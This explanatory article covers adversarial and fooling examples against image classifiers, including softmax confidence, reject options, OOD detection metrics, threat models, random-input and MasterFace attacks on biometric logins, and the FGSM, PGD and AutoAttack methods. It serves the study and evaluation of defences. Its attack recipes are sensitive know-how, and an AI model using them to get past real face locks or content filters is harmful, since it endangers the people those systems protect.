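# Adversarial examples and fooling examples: two threats to classifiers, and why many defences stop only one

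## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and when should it give no answer?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, with a number between 0 and 1 that people usually read as its confidence. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of labelled pictures. They are very accurate on new pictures of the same kind, but a picture built to mislead them can get a wrong label with a confidence close to 1. There are two different ways to cause such errors.

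In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The picture looked the same to people, but a network called GoogLeNet now labelled it a gibbon. Goodfellow later reported in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the network had 60% confidence in "panda" before the change and 99% in "gibbon" after it.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixels instead of a photograph and used an evolutionary search that kept whatever raised a network's score. Some of the resulting images look like television static, and the network labelled one of these a lion with near certainty. The network had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the search over raw pixels reached 99% confidence for only 45 of those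 classes. The median confidence across all the classes was about 22%. With a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits, the same search reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 rounds.

The altered panda is an adversarial example, a real input changed slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong label even though the right label stays the same. The static is a fooling example, an input that belongs to no class and that people cannot recognise, but that the classifier labels with high confidence. Some researchers call this a rubbish-class or distal adversarial example. Defences that stop one kind often don't stop the other, because of how a network computes its confidence and where the two kinds of picture lie among all possible pictures.

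### From scores to probabilities

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale digit of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, and a colour photograph of 227 by 227 pixels is 154,587, because each colour pixel needs three. If we treat each number as a coordinate, the picture is a single point in a space with that many dimensions, and changing the picture moves the point. Distance and direction work in this space much as they do in three dimensions.

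The network computes one raw score for each class. A function called the softmax then converts the scores z₁ to z_K of the K classes into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. With three classes the arithmetic looks like this:

| Class | Raw score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
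| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Ship | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Confidence, here and throughout, is the largest of these probabilities: 0.67.

Only the gaps between scores affect the result. Subtracting 10 from all three gives −8, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) describes this property, which programmers use to keep the exponentials from growing too large for a computer. Widening the gaps, so that the scores are 6, 3 and 0, raises the confidence to 0.95. Confidence therefore measures how far the top class leads the others, not whether that class fits the input.

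*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example in which a network gave two pictures almost the same confidence, 1.0 and 0.998. The network, trained on small colour pictures in 100 classes, was right about the first but ranked the second's true label 27th. The raw scores differed, and the logarithm of the softmax's denominator was 32.49 for the easy picture and 14.08 for the hard one, but dividing by the denominator removes that difference.

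Because the probabilities must sum to one, the network divides all the probability among the classes on its list, whatever the picture shows. If the cat-dog-ship network is given a teapot, the best it can do is assign a third to each class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that such an even split is rare because the exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, its average confidence was 91%.

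The sum-to-one rule is only part of the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 noise images to another digit network and counted any probability above 0.5 as a mistake. With a softmax, the network made that mistake on 98.35% of the images, at an average confidence of 92.8%. They then replaced the softmax with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, whose probabilities need not sum to one, so the network could answer "no" to every digit. It still made the mistake on 68% of the images, at an average confidence of 87.9%.

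### Permission to refuse

An obvious fix is to let the classifier give no answer, which researchers call a reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. In its simplest form, the classifier gives the most probable label if that label's probability is at least a threshold t, and otherwise gives no label. Raising t should reduce the errors among the remaining answers but lead to more refusals.

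Chow's rule sets the threshold from the penalties for a wrong answer and a refusal. Suppose these are 1 and 0.1. If the top label has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so refusing is better whenever p is below 0.9. The rule is optimal if p is the true probability. A softmax output is only the network's estimate of that probability, and the outputs for the gibbon and the lion are both well above 0.9.

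In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) separate two reasons for a classifier to give no answer, ambiguity and novelty. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous because it lies close to the decision boundary, the surface in the space of pictures where the top label changes. A letter of the alphabet given to a digit classifier is novel, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Low confidence is a natural sign of ambiguity, since two classes have almost equal scores near a boundary, but it is a much weaker sign of novelty. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that a threshold on softmax confidence helped somewhat with pictures from unknown classes but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

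Whether a refusal counts as success also depends on the picture. "No label" is the correct answer for static, but only second best for the panda, which people can easily label correctly. Goodfellow also makes the practical objection that spammers still gain something when a filter refuses to classify their messages. That seems right wherever a refusal causes problems, for example when a person has to review each one.

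### Close to the data and far from it

An image made of 784 random pixel values is almost always static. Within the space of possible images, real digits and photographs fill only a thin region, which researchers call the data manifold. This region is like a crumpled sheet of paper hanging in a large hall. Every point in the hall is a possible image, and the real photographs all lie on the paper. Moving along the paper turns one real picture into another, as when the panda moves its head or the light fades, while moving off it leads to images that no camera would produce.

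Both of the opening pictures are off the manifold, but the altered panda is very close to it, right beside the original photograph, while the static is far away. Training pictures cover only the manifold, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks of the kind they tested behave reasonably only on a very thin manifold around those pictures.

Distance from the training data matters if a classifier is to catch both adversarial and fooling examples by rejecting novel inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues list adversarial examples among the novel inputs that a classifier might reject. Bendale and Boult point out that an adversarial image is close to a training image, at least in pixels, and they looked for a layer inside the network where it would be further away. If a rejection rule could measure only pixel distance, the altered panda would look about as familiar as the original.

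Designers usually assume that a classifier will receive only inputs from the source that supplied its training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. An input from any other source is out-of-distribution (OOD), even if people can easily recognise it. For example, a sharp photograph of a bedroom is OOD for a network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A fooling example is an extreme case because it is both OOD and unrecognisable. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and rejects it if the score passes a threshold.

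Confidence itself can serve as the score, with low confidence marking an input as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that this works better than the 91% confidence on noise would suggest, because real digits tended to get even higher confidence.

### Grading a detector

A threshold that rejects more unfamiliar inputs also rejects more familiar ones, so a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a detector. Researchers mostly report two other numbers, and an invented example shows how both work.

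In this example, a classifier sees twenty familiar pictures and five unfamiliar ones, and its confidence is the score. Of the familiar pictures, ten have a confidence of 0.99, nine have 0.80 and one has 0.50. The unfamiliar pictures have 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar picture as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Pairing each of the 5 unfamiliar pictures with each of the 20 familiar ones gives 100 pairs. The unfamiliar picture at 0.90 is ranked as more suspicious than 10 of the familiar ones, the pictures at 0.70 and 0.60 are each ranked as more suspicious than 19, and the last two are each ranked as more suspicious than all 20. The detector therefore orders 10 + 19 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 88 of the 100 pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. Guessing would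 give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Here that means accepting nineteen of the twenty familiar pictures, which requires a threshold of 0.80. The detector then also accepts one of the five unfamiliar pictures, the one at 0.90, so the FPR@95 is 20%. Lower is better. "Positive" here means familiar, which can confuse readers who expect a positive result to be an alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defined the measure this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same convention.

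AUROC and FPR@95 can give very different impressions of the same detector, and a detector with a fairly high AUROC can still be useless at the threshold someone would have to use. Liang and colleagues tested plain confidence on a network trained on ten classes, using pictures from another collection as the unfamiliar input. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR@95 was 34.7%, so the detector accepted more than a third of the unfamiliar pictures. With a network trained on 100 classes and random noise as the unfamiliar input, the AUROC was 81.8%, but the detector accepted 95.4% of the noise.

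### What an attacker may change and know

Both measures average over a fixed set of inputs that nobody has tuned to evade the detector. An attacker searches for an input that gets past it, so a good average gives little assurance. Researchers specify what a defence should withstand in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do.

For adversarial examples, the attacker is normally limited in the size of the change they can make, so size has to be defined. Suppose an image has four pixel values and the attacker changes them by +2, −2, +2 and −2. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any value, which is 2. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 4 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is 4. If the attacker instead changes one value by 4 and leaves the other three alone, the L2 norm is still 4, but the L-infinity norm doubles to 4.

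The L-infinity and L2 norms of a change to a full-sized image can differ greatly. If a colour photograph is stored as 154,587 numbers from 0 to 255, raising each number by 1 produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 393. Changing one number from 0 to 255 makes both norms 255.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that with an L-infinity budget, no pixel may change by more than ε. For the panda, ε was 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A budget can also allow visible changes. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, a quarter of the range from no ink to full ink, and people could still read the digits. A budget must ensure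 that the correct label stays the same after the change. A fooling example has no original to stay close to, so this kind of budget does not apply to it.

Carlini and colleagues admit that such budgets describe real attackers poorly. They defend the budgets as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

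The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between them. Keeping a model private gives less protection than it seems to, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Goodfellow notes that an attacker can train a substitute model and fool the hidden one with pictures made for the substitute.

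Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Under this assumption, defences are tested with adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If a classifier gains an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, an old attack that tries only to change the label may well trigger it. An adaptive attack searches for a change that alters the label while keeping the detector's score low.

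In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the share of defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, they designed a new attack for each of thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past them all. Under these attacks, most of the defended networks were no more accurate than an undefended one.

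## How do the two threat models differ?

Written as mathematics, the two threats are different search problems. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the one behind adversarial examples. They took an image x that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

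Here f is the network's choice of label, so the solution is the closest image to x that the network calls l. Most later researchers fix the size of the change instead and ask how much harm it can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the usual form:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the right label y. A common choice for L is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.51 when the probability is 0.6 and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

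Both versions assume that y is still the correct label for the changed image. Szegedy and colleagues argued that tiny changes to a picture do not normally change what it shows. This assumption also lets researchers grade a classifier without labelling each altered image by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues described the method as copying labels from nearby points.

A fooling attack has no x to start from. The attacker picks a class c and solves:

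maximise p_c(x) over all images x, subject to people recognising nothing in x

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. Without the condition about people, a clear photograph of a lion would be a perfect solution for "lion". Unfortunately nobody can write that condition as a formula. Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their search, which rewarded only the class score. They had hoped for recognisable pictures and found afterwards that most of them were not. The condition also depends on how one asks: people who choose between two labels can often guess the network's answer, according to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, but in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* they did no better than chance on images like static.

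An adversarial attack searches a much smaller part of the image space than a fooling attack, which can use any image. With handwritten digits and an adversarial budget of 0.25, each of the 784 pixels can move within a band at most half as wide as its full range, so the permitted images fill at most 0.5⁷⁸⁴ of the space, about one part in 10²³⁶.

| | Adversarial example | Fooling example |
|---|---|---|
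| Starting point | A real input with a known label | Anything, including noise or a blank image |
| Constraint | The change must stay within the budget | People must recognise nothing in the result |
| Right answer | The original label | No label |
| Type of error | A wrong label in place of the right one | A false positive: a class where there is none |
| Role of the human observer | Labels the original, and would give the changed input the same label | Judges the finished input |
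| Usual success measure | Share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong under attack | Confidence reached, or share of meaningless inputs accepted |

### What a refusal is worth

The difference in what counts as a right answer has the largest practical consequences. Suppose a classifier with a reject option receives 100 perturbed photographs and 100 images of static, and refuses them all. It gives no wrong labels, but it is right on all 100 images of static, which it should refuse, and on none of the photographs, which it should label correctly. A defence paper that reports only the number of wrong labels can hide this difference.

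Goodfellow's argument about spammers shows why the difference matters in practice. A filter that declines to classify a spam message must still either deliver it or hold it for someone to sort from the legitimate mail.

How much a refusal hinders an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a published lecture, gives the example of an intruder at a secure building who has to make a face recognition system identify them as someone with access. A refusal stops this intruder completely, whether the input was a perturbed photograph or static.

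A reject option also gives attackers a new target. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) lists four attacker goals, the mildest of which is to reduce the classifier's confidence without changing its label. This achieves little against a classifier that must always answer. But if the classifier refuses whenever its confidence is below a threshold, the same attack can make it refuse a picture that it would otherwise have labelled correctly. An attacker gains nothing by doing this to static, because the classifier should refuse static anyway.

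### How much freedom does the attacker have?

The budget ε is a convenient limit for researchers, but few real attackers would have a reason to stay within it. Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by which inputs they can submit, and looked for a realistic scenario for each category. The last column below applies their categories to fooling examples.

| Kind of freedom | What the attacker may submit | Scenario | Would static do? |
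|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found | No |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Pirated video stream | No |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to people | Voice assistant with a listener in the room | Only if nobody finds it odd |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content or function | Spam, malware | No |
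| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Stolen phone | Yes |

A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past software that looks for copyrighted video. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will accept a cropped picture or a film of someone else's television, as long as they can follow the fight. Static would also get past the software, but nobody would watch it. The pirate can use a small perturbation but doesn't need to keep it small.

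In the voice assistant scenario, an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or an advertisement so that the device unlocks a door or buys something. Gilmer and colleagues cite experiments in which devices acted on sounds that listeners could not understand, the audio equivalent of fooling examples, and later work that hid commands in recordings 99% similar to the originals. The room affects which kind of sound would alarm a listener less. For example, a short burst of noise might go unnoticed in a busy kitchen. The scenario also needs some luck, because someone has to be listening and the device must not confirm the command out loud.

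A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone needs to fool only the face lock. The thief could use a mask, a perturbed photograph or a sheet of static, as long as it works through the phone's physical sensor. The designer of a face lock therefore has to worry about both adversarial and fooling examples, while the designer of a copyright filter can largely ignore fooling examples.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which the attacker had to make an undetectable change. A less noticeable change often helps, but an attacker who can't make one will usually make a larger change or start from a different input. Their best-known example is the altered stop sign that misleads a self-driving car. Knocking the sign over works every time and takes no expertise, whereas a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the car's own network.

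The researchers also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the limit on how much each pixel may change. The best defended digit classifier of the time had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. When the researchers altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to zero. In another attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, without any knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. People could still read the digits in both cases. Sometimes an attacker who is free to choose the image doesn't need to change anything, because every classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong and the attacker can submit one of those. Many defences against small perturbations increase the number of ordinary pictures that a classifier gets wrong.

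Researchers who study small perturbations have replies to this. Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, calls the budgeted game the fruit fly of the field, a simple system that people study because it is clear and difficult. On this view, researchers want to know how a classifier behaves on every possible input but have labels only for the data, so they use the budget to mark the region where they can safely copy those labels. The perturbations don't have to be invisible, and Goodfellow would make ε as large as possible without changing the true class. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) argues instead that small and large perturbations matter equally for security because a machine cannot tell them apart.

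Goodfellow's defence of the budget as a measuring tool seems sound, since answers are hard to grade when, as with fooling examples, there is no label to copy. The budget is a much weaker guide to security because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, the defences that do best under it have not carried over to other kinds of attack.

### Noise at the login screen

Fooling examples look most like a practical threat in login systems. Nguyen and colleagues imagined an intruder who presents white noise in place of a face, a voice or a fingerprint. In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) tested a crude version of this attack, in which the attacker submits random numbers without searching for an input that works.

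The systems in the study are classifiers that either accept or reject a sample. Designers train them on samples from the right user and from other users, then report the false positive rate, the share of other users' samples that the system accepts. This rate can greatly understate how often the system accepts random noise. Suppose a system measures one feature between 0 and 1, and the right user always scores below 0.5 while everyone else scores above it. A boundary at 0.5 classifies every person correctly but accepts half of all numbers drawn uniformly at random from that range. This can happen because training does not penalise the classifier for how it labels regions that contain no training samples.

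Zhao and colleagues built 16 systems, using four kinds of data (faces, voices, walking and touchscreen swipes) and four learning methods. The face systems turn each picture into 512 numbers, called a feature vector, before they decide. The vectors from a user's real pictures filled only about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸ of the possible space. Yet one face system, which used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), accepted 78% of random vectors and only 3% of other people's samples. Nine of the 16 systems accepted random vectors more often than other people's samples.

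An attacker needs unusual access to submit feature vectors directly. When the researchers submitted 100,000 images of random pixels instead, the random forest accepted only 2% of them. The worst of the four face systems accepted 12%, while it accepted 5% of other people's samples. An attacker would still have to bypass the camera to submit these images. The researchers also skipped the usual step of locating a face in the picture, since noise contains none. A system that required a detected face would presumably have rejected most of these images.

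To fix this, they added random vectors, labelled "reject", to the training data. This cut the random forest's acceptance of random vectors from 78% to about zero, but the worst system's acceptance of noise images did not improve, going from 12% to 14%. Adding noise images to the training data as well cut that rate to about zero. Each kind of noise needed its own training examples, and none of these tests involved an attacker who searched for an input the system would still accept.

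These results bear on a disagreement within Gilmer's team. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a classifier should be easier to attack if its mistakes fill a larger volume of input space. Goodfellow disagrees in the same paper, arguing that vulnerability depends on how easily an attacker can find the mistakes, even if they fill no volume. Each view can be right for a different kind of attacker. If someone guesses blindly at a login screen, their chance of success equals the fraction of input space that the system accepts. An attacker who can search for accepted inputs can succeed even when that fraction is far smaller.

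An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of enrolled users. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (2023) models an outsider who submits random inputs until one matches anybody in the database. As an invented example, suppose a guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one user, and 10,000 users are enrolled. If the matches are independent, each guess has a 9.5% chance of matching someone, and an attacker has an even chance of getting in within seven guesses.

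Many modern face recognition systems accept a picture only if its feature vector is close enough to a stored one. In a test on artificial data, Zhao and colleagues found that a rule of this kind accepted almost no random vectors but made more errors on ordinary users. Attackers can still do better than chance against such systems with *MasterFaces*, artificial faces designed to match as many people as possible. Early MasterFaces worked no better on modern systems than a stranger's face, but in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) made the attack effective again by buying access to the same commercial service that the target system used. They used the service's similarity scores to work out which feature vectors lay close to the most faces, then reconstructed faces from those vectors.

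With 5 to 30 login attempts, their faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as ordinary strangers' faces would. The absolute risk is still small. If a stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, 30 independent attempts succeed about 0.3% of the time, and the largest increase at that setting, about eightfold, brings this to roughly 2.4%. False matches also happen without an attacker. In *Coincidental Generation* (2023), a system trained to recognise celebrities matched 144 of 1,000 synthetic portraits to real people.

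As with static, the right answer for a MasterFace is "no match", and a refusal is a full success. But people can see that it is a face, so a filter that removes meaningless images would let it through.

### One name or two?

Serban and colleagues trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers got messages past simple spam filters by changing the words. People called this adversarial classification, and later an evasion attack, and attackers could make changes as large as they liked. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in 2013 for images with barely visible changes. Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, claims credit for the term and notes that Battista Biggio's group had published similar attacks earlier the same year. Nguyen and colleagues introduced "fooling images", or more generally "fooling examples", in 2014.

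Goodfellow at first defined adversarial and rubbish-class examples separately, but by 2018 preferred a much broader definition, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The input doesn't have to be a slightly altered copy of another input. Static designed to fool a classifier qualifies, and so does a photograph that Goodfellow took of an apple in a mesh bag to confuse a classifier. The attack doesn't have to succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

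Other researchers kept the two threats separate. Papernot and colleagues observed that a fooling image has no source class, because the attacker wants a particular label but there is no correct label to move away from. *Fooling Examples* presents such images as a separate property of neural networks, and uses "adversarial example" for inputs that deceive a network without deceiving people. Goodfellow acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition.

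The broad definition makes sense for a security team, because an attacker can use either kind of input to get past a classifier. It is less useful for judging a defence. If someone reports that a method "stops adversarial examples", readers need to know whether the inputs had a correct label, and whether the method found it.

### Cases that fit neither definition

Sometimes a change alters what a picture shows but not the classifier's output. Goodfellow measured distances between handwritten digits and found a 4 and a 9 separated by an L2 distance of 2.83. Adding random noise to a 4 gave a larger L2 distance, 4.8, but left it plainly a 4. A classifier that kept its output the same for every L2 change of up to 3 would still label the first picture "4" after it had become a 9. This mistake is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the correct label changes and the output doesn't. The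 L-infinity norm works better here, because the noise measured 0.3 while the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart. This is one reason Goodfellow prefers it for images.

Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, erased the content altogether. The attack changes a real image heavily while pushing the network to keep its original label, until people would get the image wrong or decline to name it. If g is the label that an ideal observer would give, the condition is:

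g(x′) ≠ g(x) and f(x′) = g(x)

An attack on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.9, almost the full range of each pixel, made the images nearly unrecognisable. The network still labelled about 75% of them correctly after one step of the attack, and more than 99% after five. Borji gives the example of a self-driving car that sees a green light from a distance. After an attacker obscures the image, the car remains confident that the light is green, even though it may have turned red.

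The finished image looks like a fooling example, since people see nothing in it and the network confidently assigns it a class. However, it has a source class, and the network's label matches it. The label "7" is correct if the question is what the image was made from, but wrong if the question is what it now shows. A photograph of a bedroom, perturbed until an animal classifier confidently accepts it, is a different kind of mixed case, because people recognise it easily but none of the classifier's labels is right.

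Borji treats an image as unrecognisable to people if it is a large distance from the original. This is only a rough substitute for testing recognition because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, shifting a photograph sideways by a single pixel usually produces a large distance under any of the standard norms, and hardly anyone would notice the difference.

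## How is each kind of input made?

To make either kind of input, an attacker searches for an image that raises or lowers one of the network's outputs. The search usually uses the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the output would change if each pixel value rose slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list in one pass back through the network. Developers use the same algorithm in training to adjust the weights, the internal numbers that determine the network's outputs, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Computing the gradient requires white-box access, but some searches need only the network's outputs.

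### The smallest change that works

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l. They could not search for it directly, because a label switches abruptly from one class to another and leaves no gradient to follow. They worked with the loss for label l instead, which falls smoothly as the network gives l more probability, and added a penalty for the size of the change:

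minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a wrong label l and a value for c, the weight of the penalty.
2. Find the r that minimises the sum, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that works from gradients. The version they used keeps every pixel within its permitted range.
3. Check whether the network gives x + r the label l.
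4. Repeat with other values of c, and keep the closest image that has the label.

If c is too large, the optimiser barely alters the picture and the label stays the same, while a c that is too small changes the label but alters the picture more than necessary. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the last step as a line search for the c that gives the adversarial example closest to the original picture. The result is only approximate because a neural network's loss has many dips. The method would find the true minimum if the loss were shaped like a single bowl.

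This method found an adversarial example for every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. They altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion, measured as a root-mean-square change per pixel value, was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image.

Random changes of a similar size have almost no effect. One of the digit networks misread every training digit after adversarial changes that averaged 0.058 by the same measure, but random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on the same digits.

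### One step along the gradient

Running an optimiser for every image is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the image, J is the loss for the right label y, θ is the weights, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient. Every pixel then changes by ε, the maximum allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss.

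Suppose an image has four pixels, the gradient of the loss is 0.5, −0.1, 2.0 and −0.8, and ε is 0.1. The method changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. If the gradient stays the same over that distance, the loss rises by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.8) = 0.34, and no other change within the L-infinity budget would raise it more. For a real network this is an approximation that depends on the loss being nearly linear in the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues also used this near-linearity to explain why adversarial examples exist.

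Tests of the method used MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two of the networks tested were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Network | Data | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
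| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout networks of this kind got only about 1% of unaltered digits wrong. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since none of these networks had any defence, but they showed that an attacker could cause confident errors with about as much computation as one training step. The two budgets are not comparable, because the CIFAR-10 budget applies to pixels that the researchers had rescaled.

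### Many small steps

One large step can overshoot, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss some distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the rule as:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

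Here α is the step size, L is the loss, and Π is the projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel separately. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, four upward steps of 0.01 would take it to 0.54, and the projection sets it back to 0.53. Under an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. The fast gradient sign method is PGD with a single step of size ε.

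On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255, they took 7 or 20 steps of 2 with a budget of 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so a pixel's value can reach the edge of its allowed range and still move back.

Mądry and colleagues also started from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and repeated the attack from many such points. In one test they ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbed images, but the final losses were very similar, with none far above the rest. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

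The extra steps matter most against a partly resistant network. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand perturbations, and it labelled 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Testing with only the one-step method would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

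### The standard test suite

PGD sometimes misses adversarial examples that exist, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function as two common reasons.

The softmax causes the problem with the loss. When a network's confidence in the right label is extremely close to 1, the gradient of the loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any labels. Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 network on which almost all the gradient values were zero. Dividing its scores by a constant kept the same labels but made PGD far more effective.

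They therefore designed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

−(z_y − the largest other score) / (the largest score − the third largest)

where z_y is the score for the right label. Take the cat, dog and ship scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the softmax example, with "cat" as the right label. The loss is −(2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = −0.5. Tripling the scores to 6, 3 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.95, but the loss is still −0.5.

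One version of PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

Croce and Hein combined two versions of this attack, one for each loss, with two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack, to make AutoAttack. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label, while Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as withstanding AutoAttack only if all four attacks fail. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) summarises the original results for 49 defences that involve no randomness. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 defences and more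 than 30 for eight.

AutoAttack was still the standard attack suite in 2026. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), RobustBench, the reference benchmark for defences against small perturbations, uses it. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a defence that changes what counts as an error can still look much stronger under it than it is.

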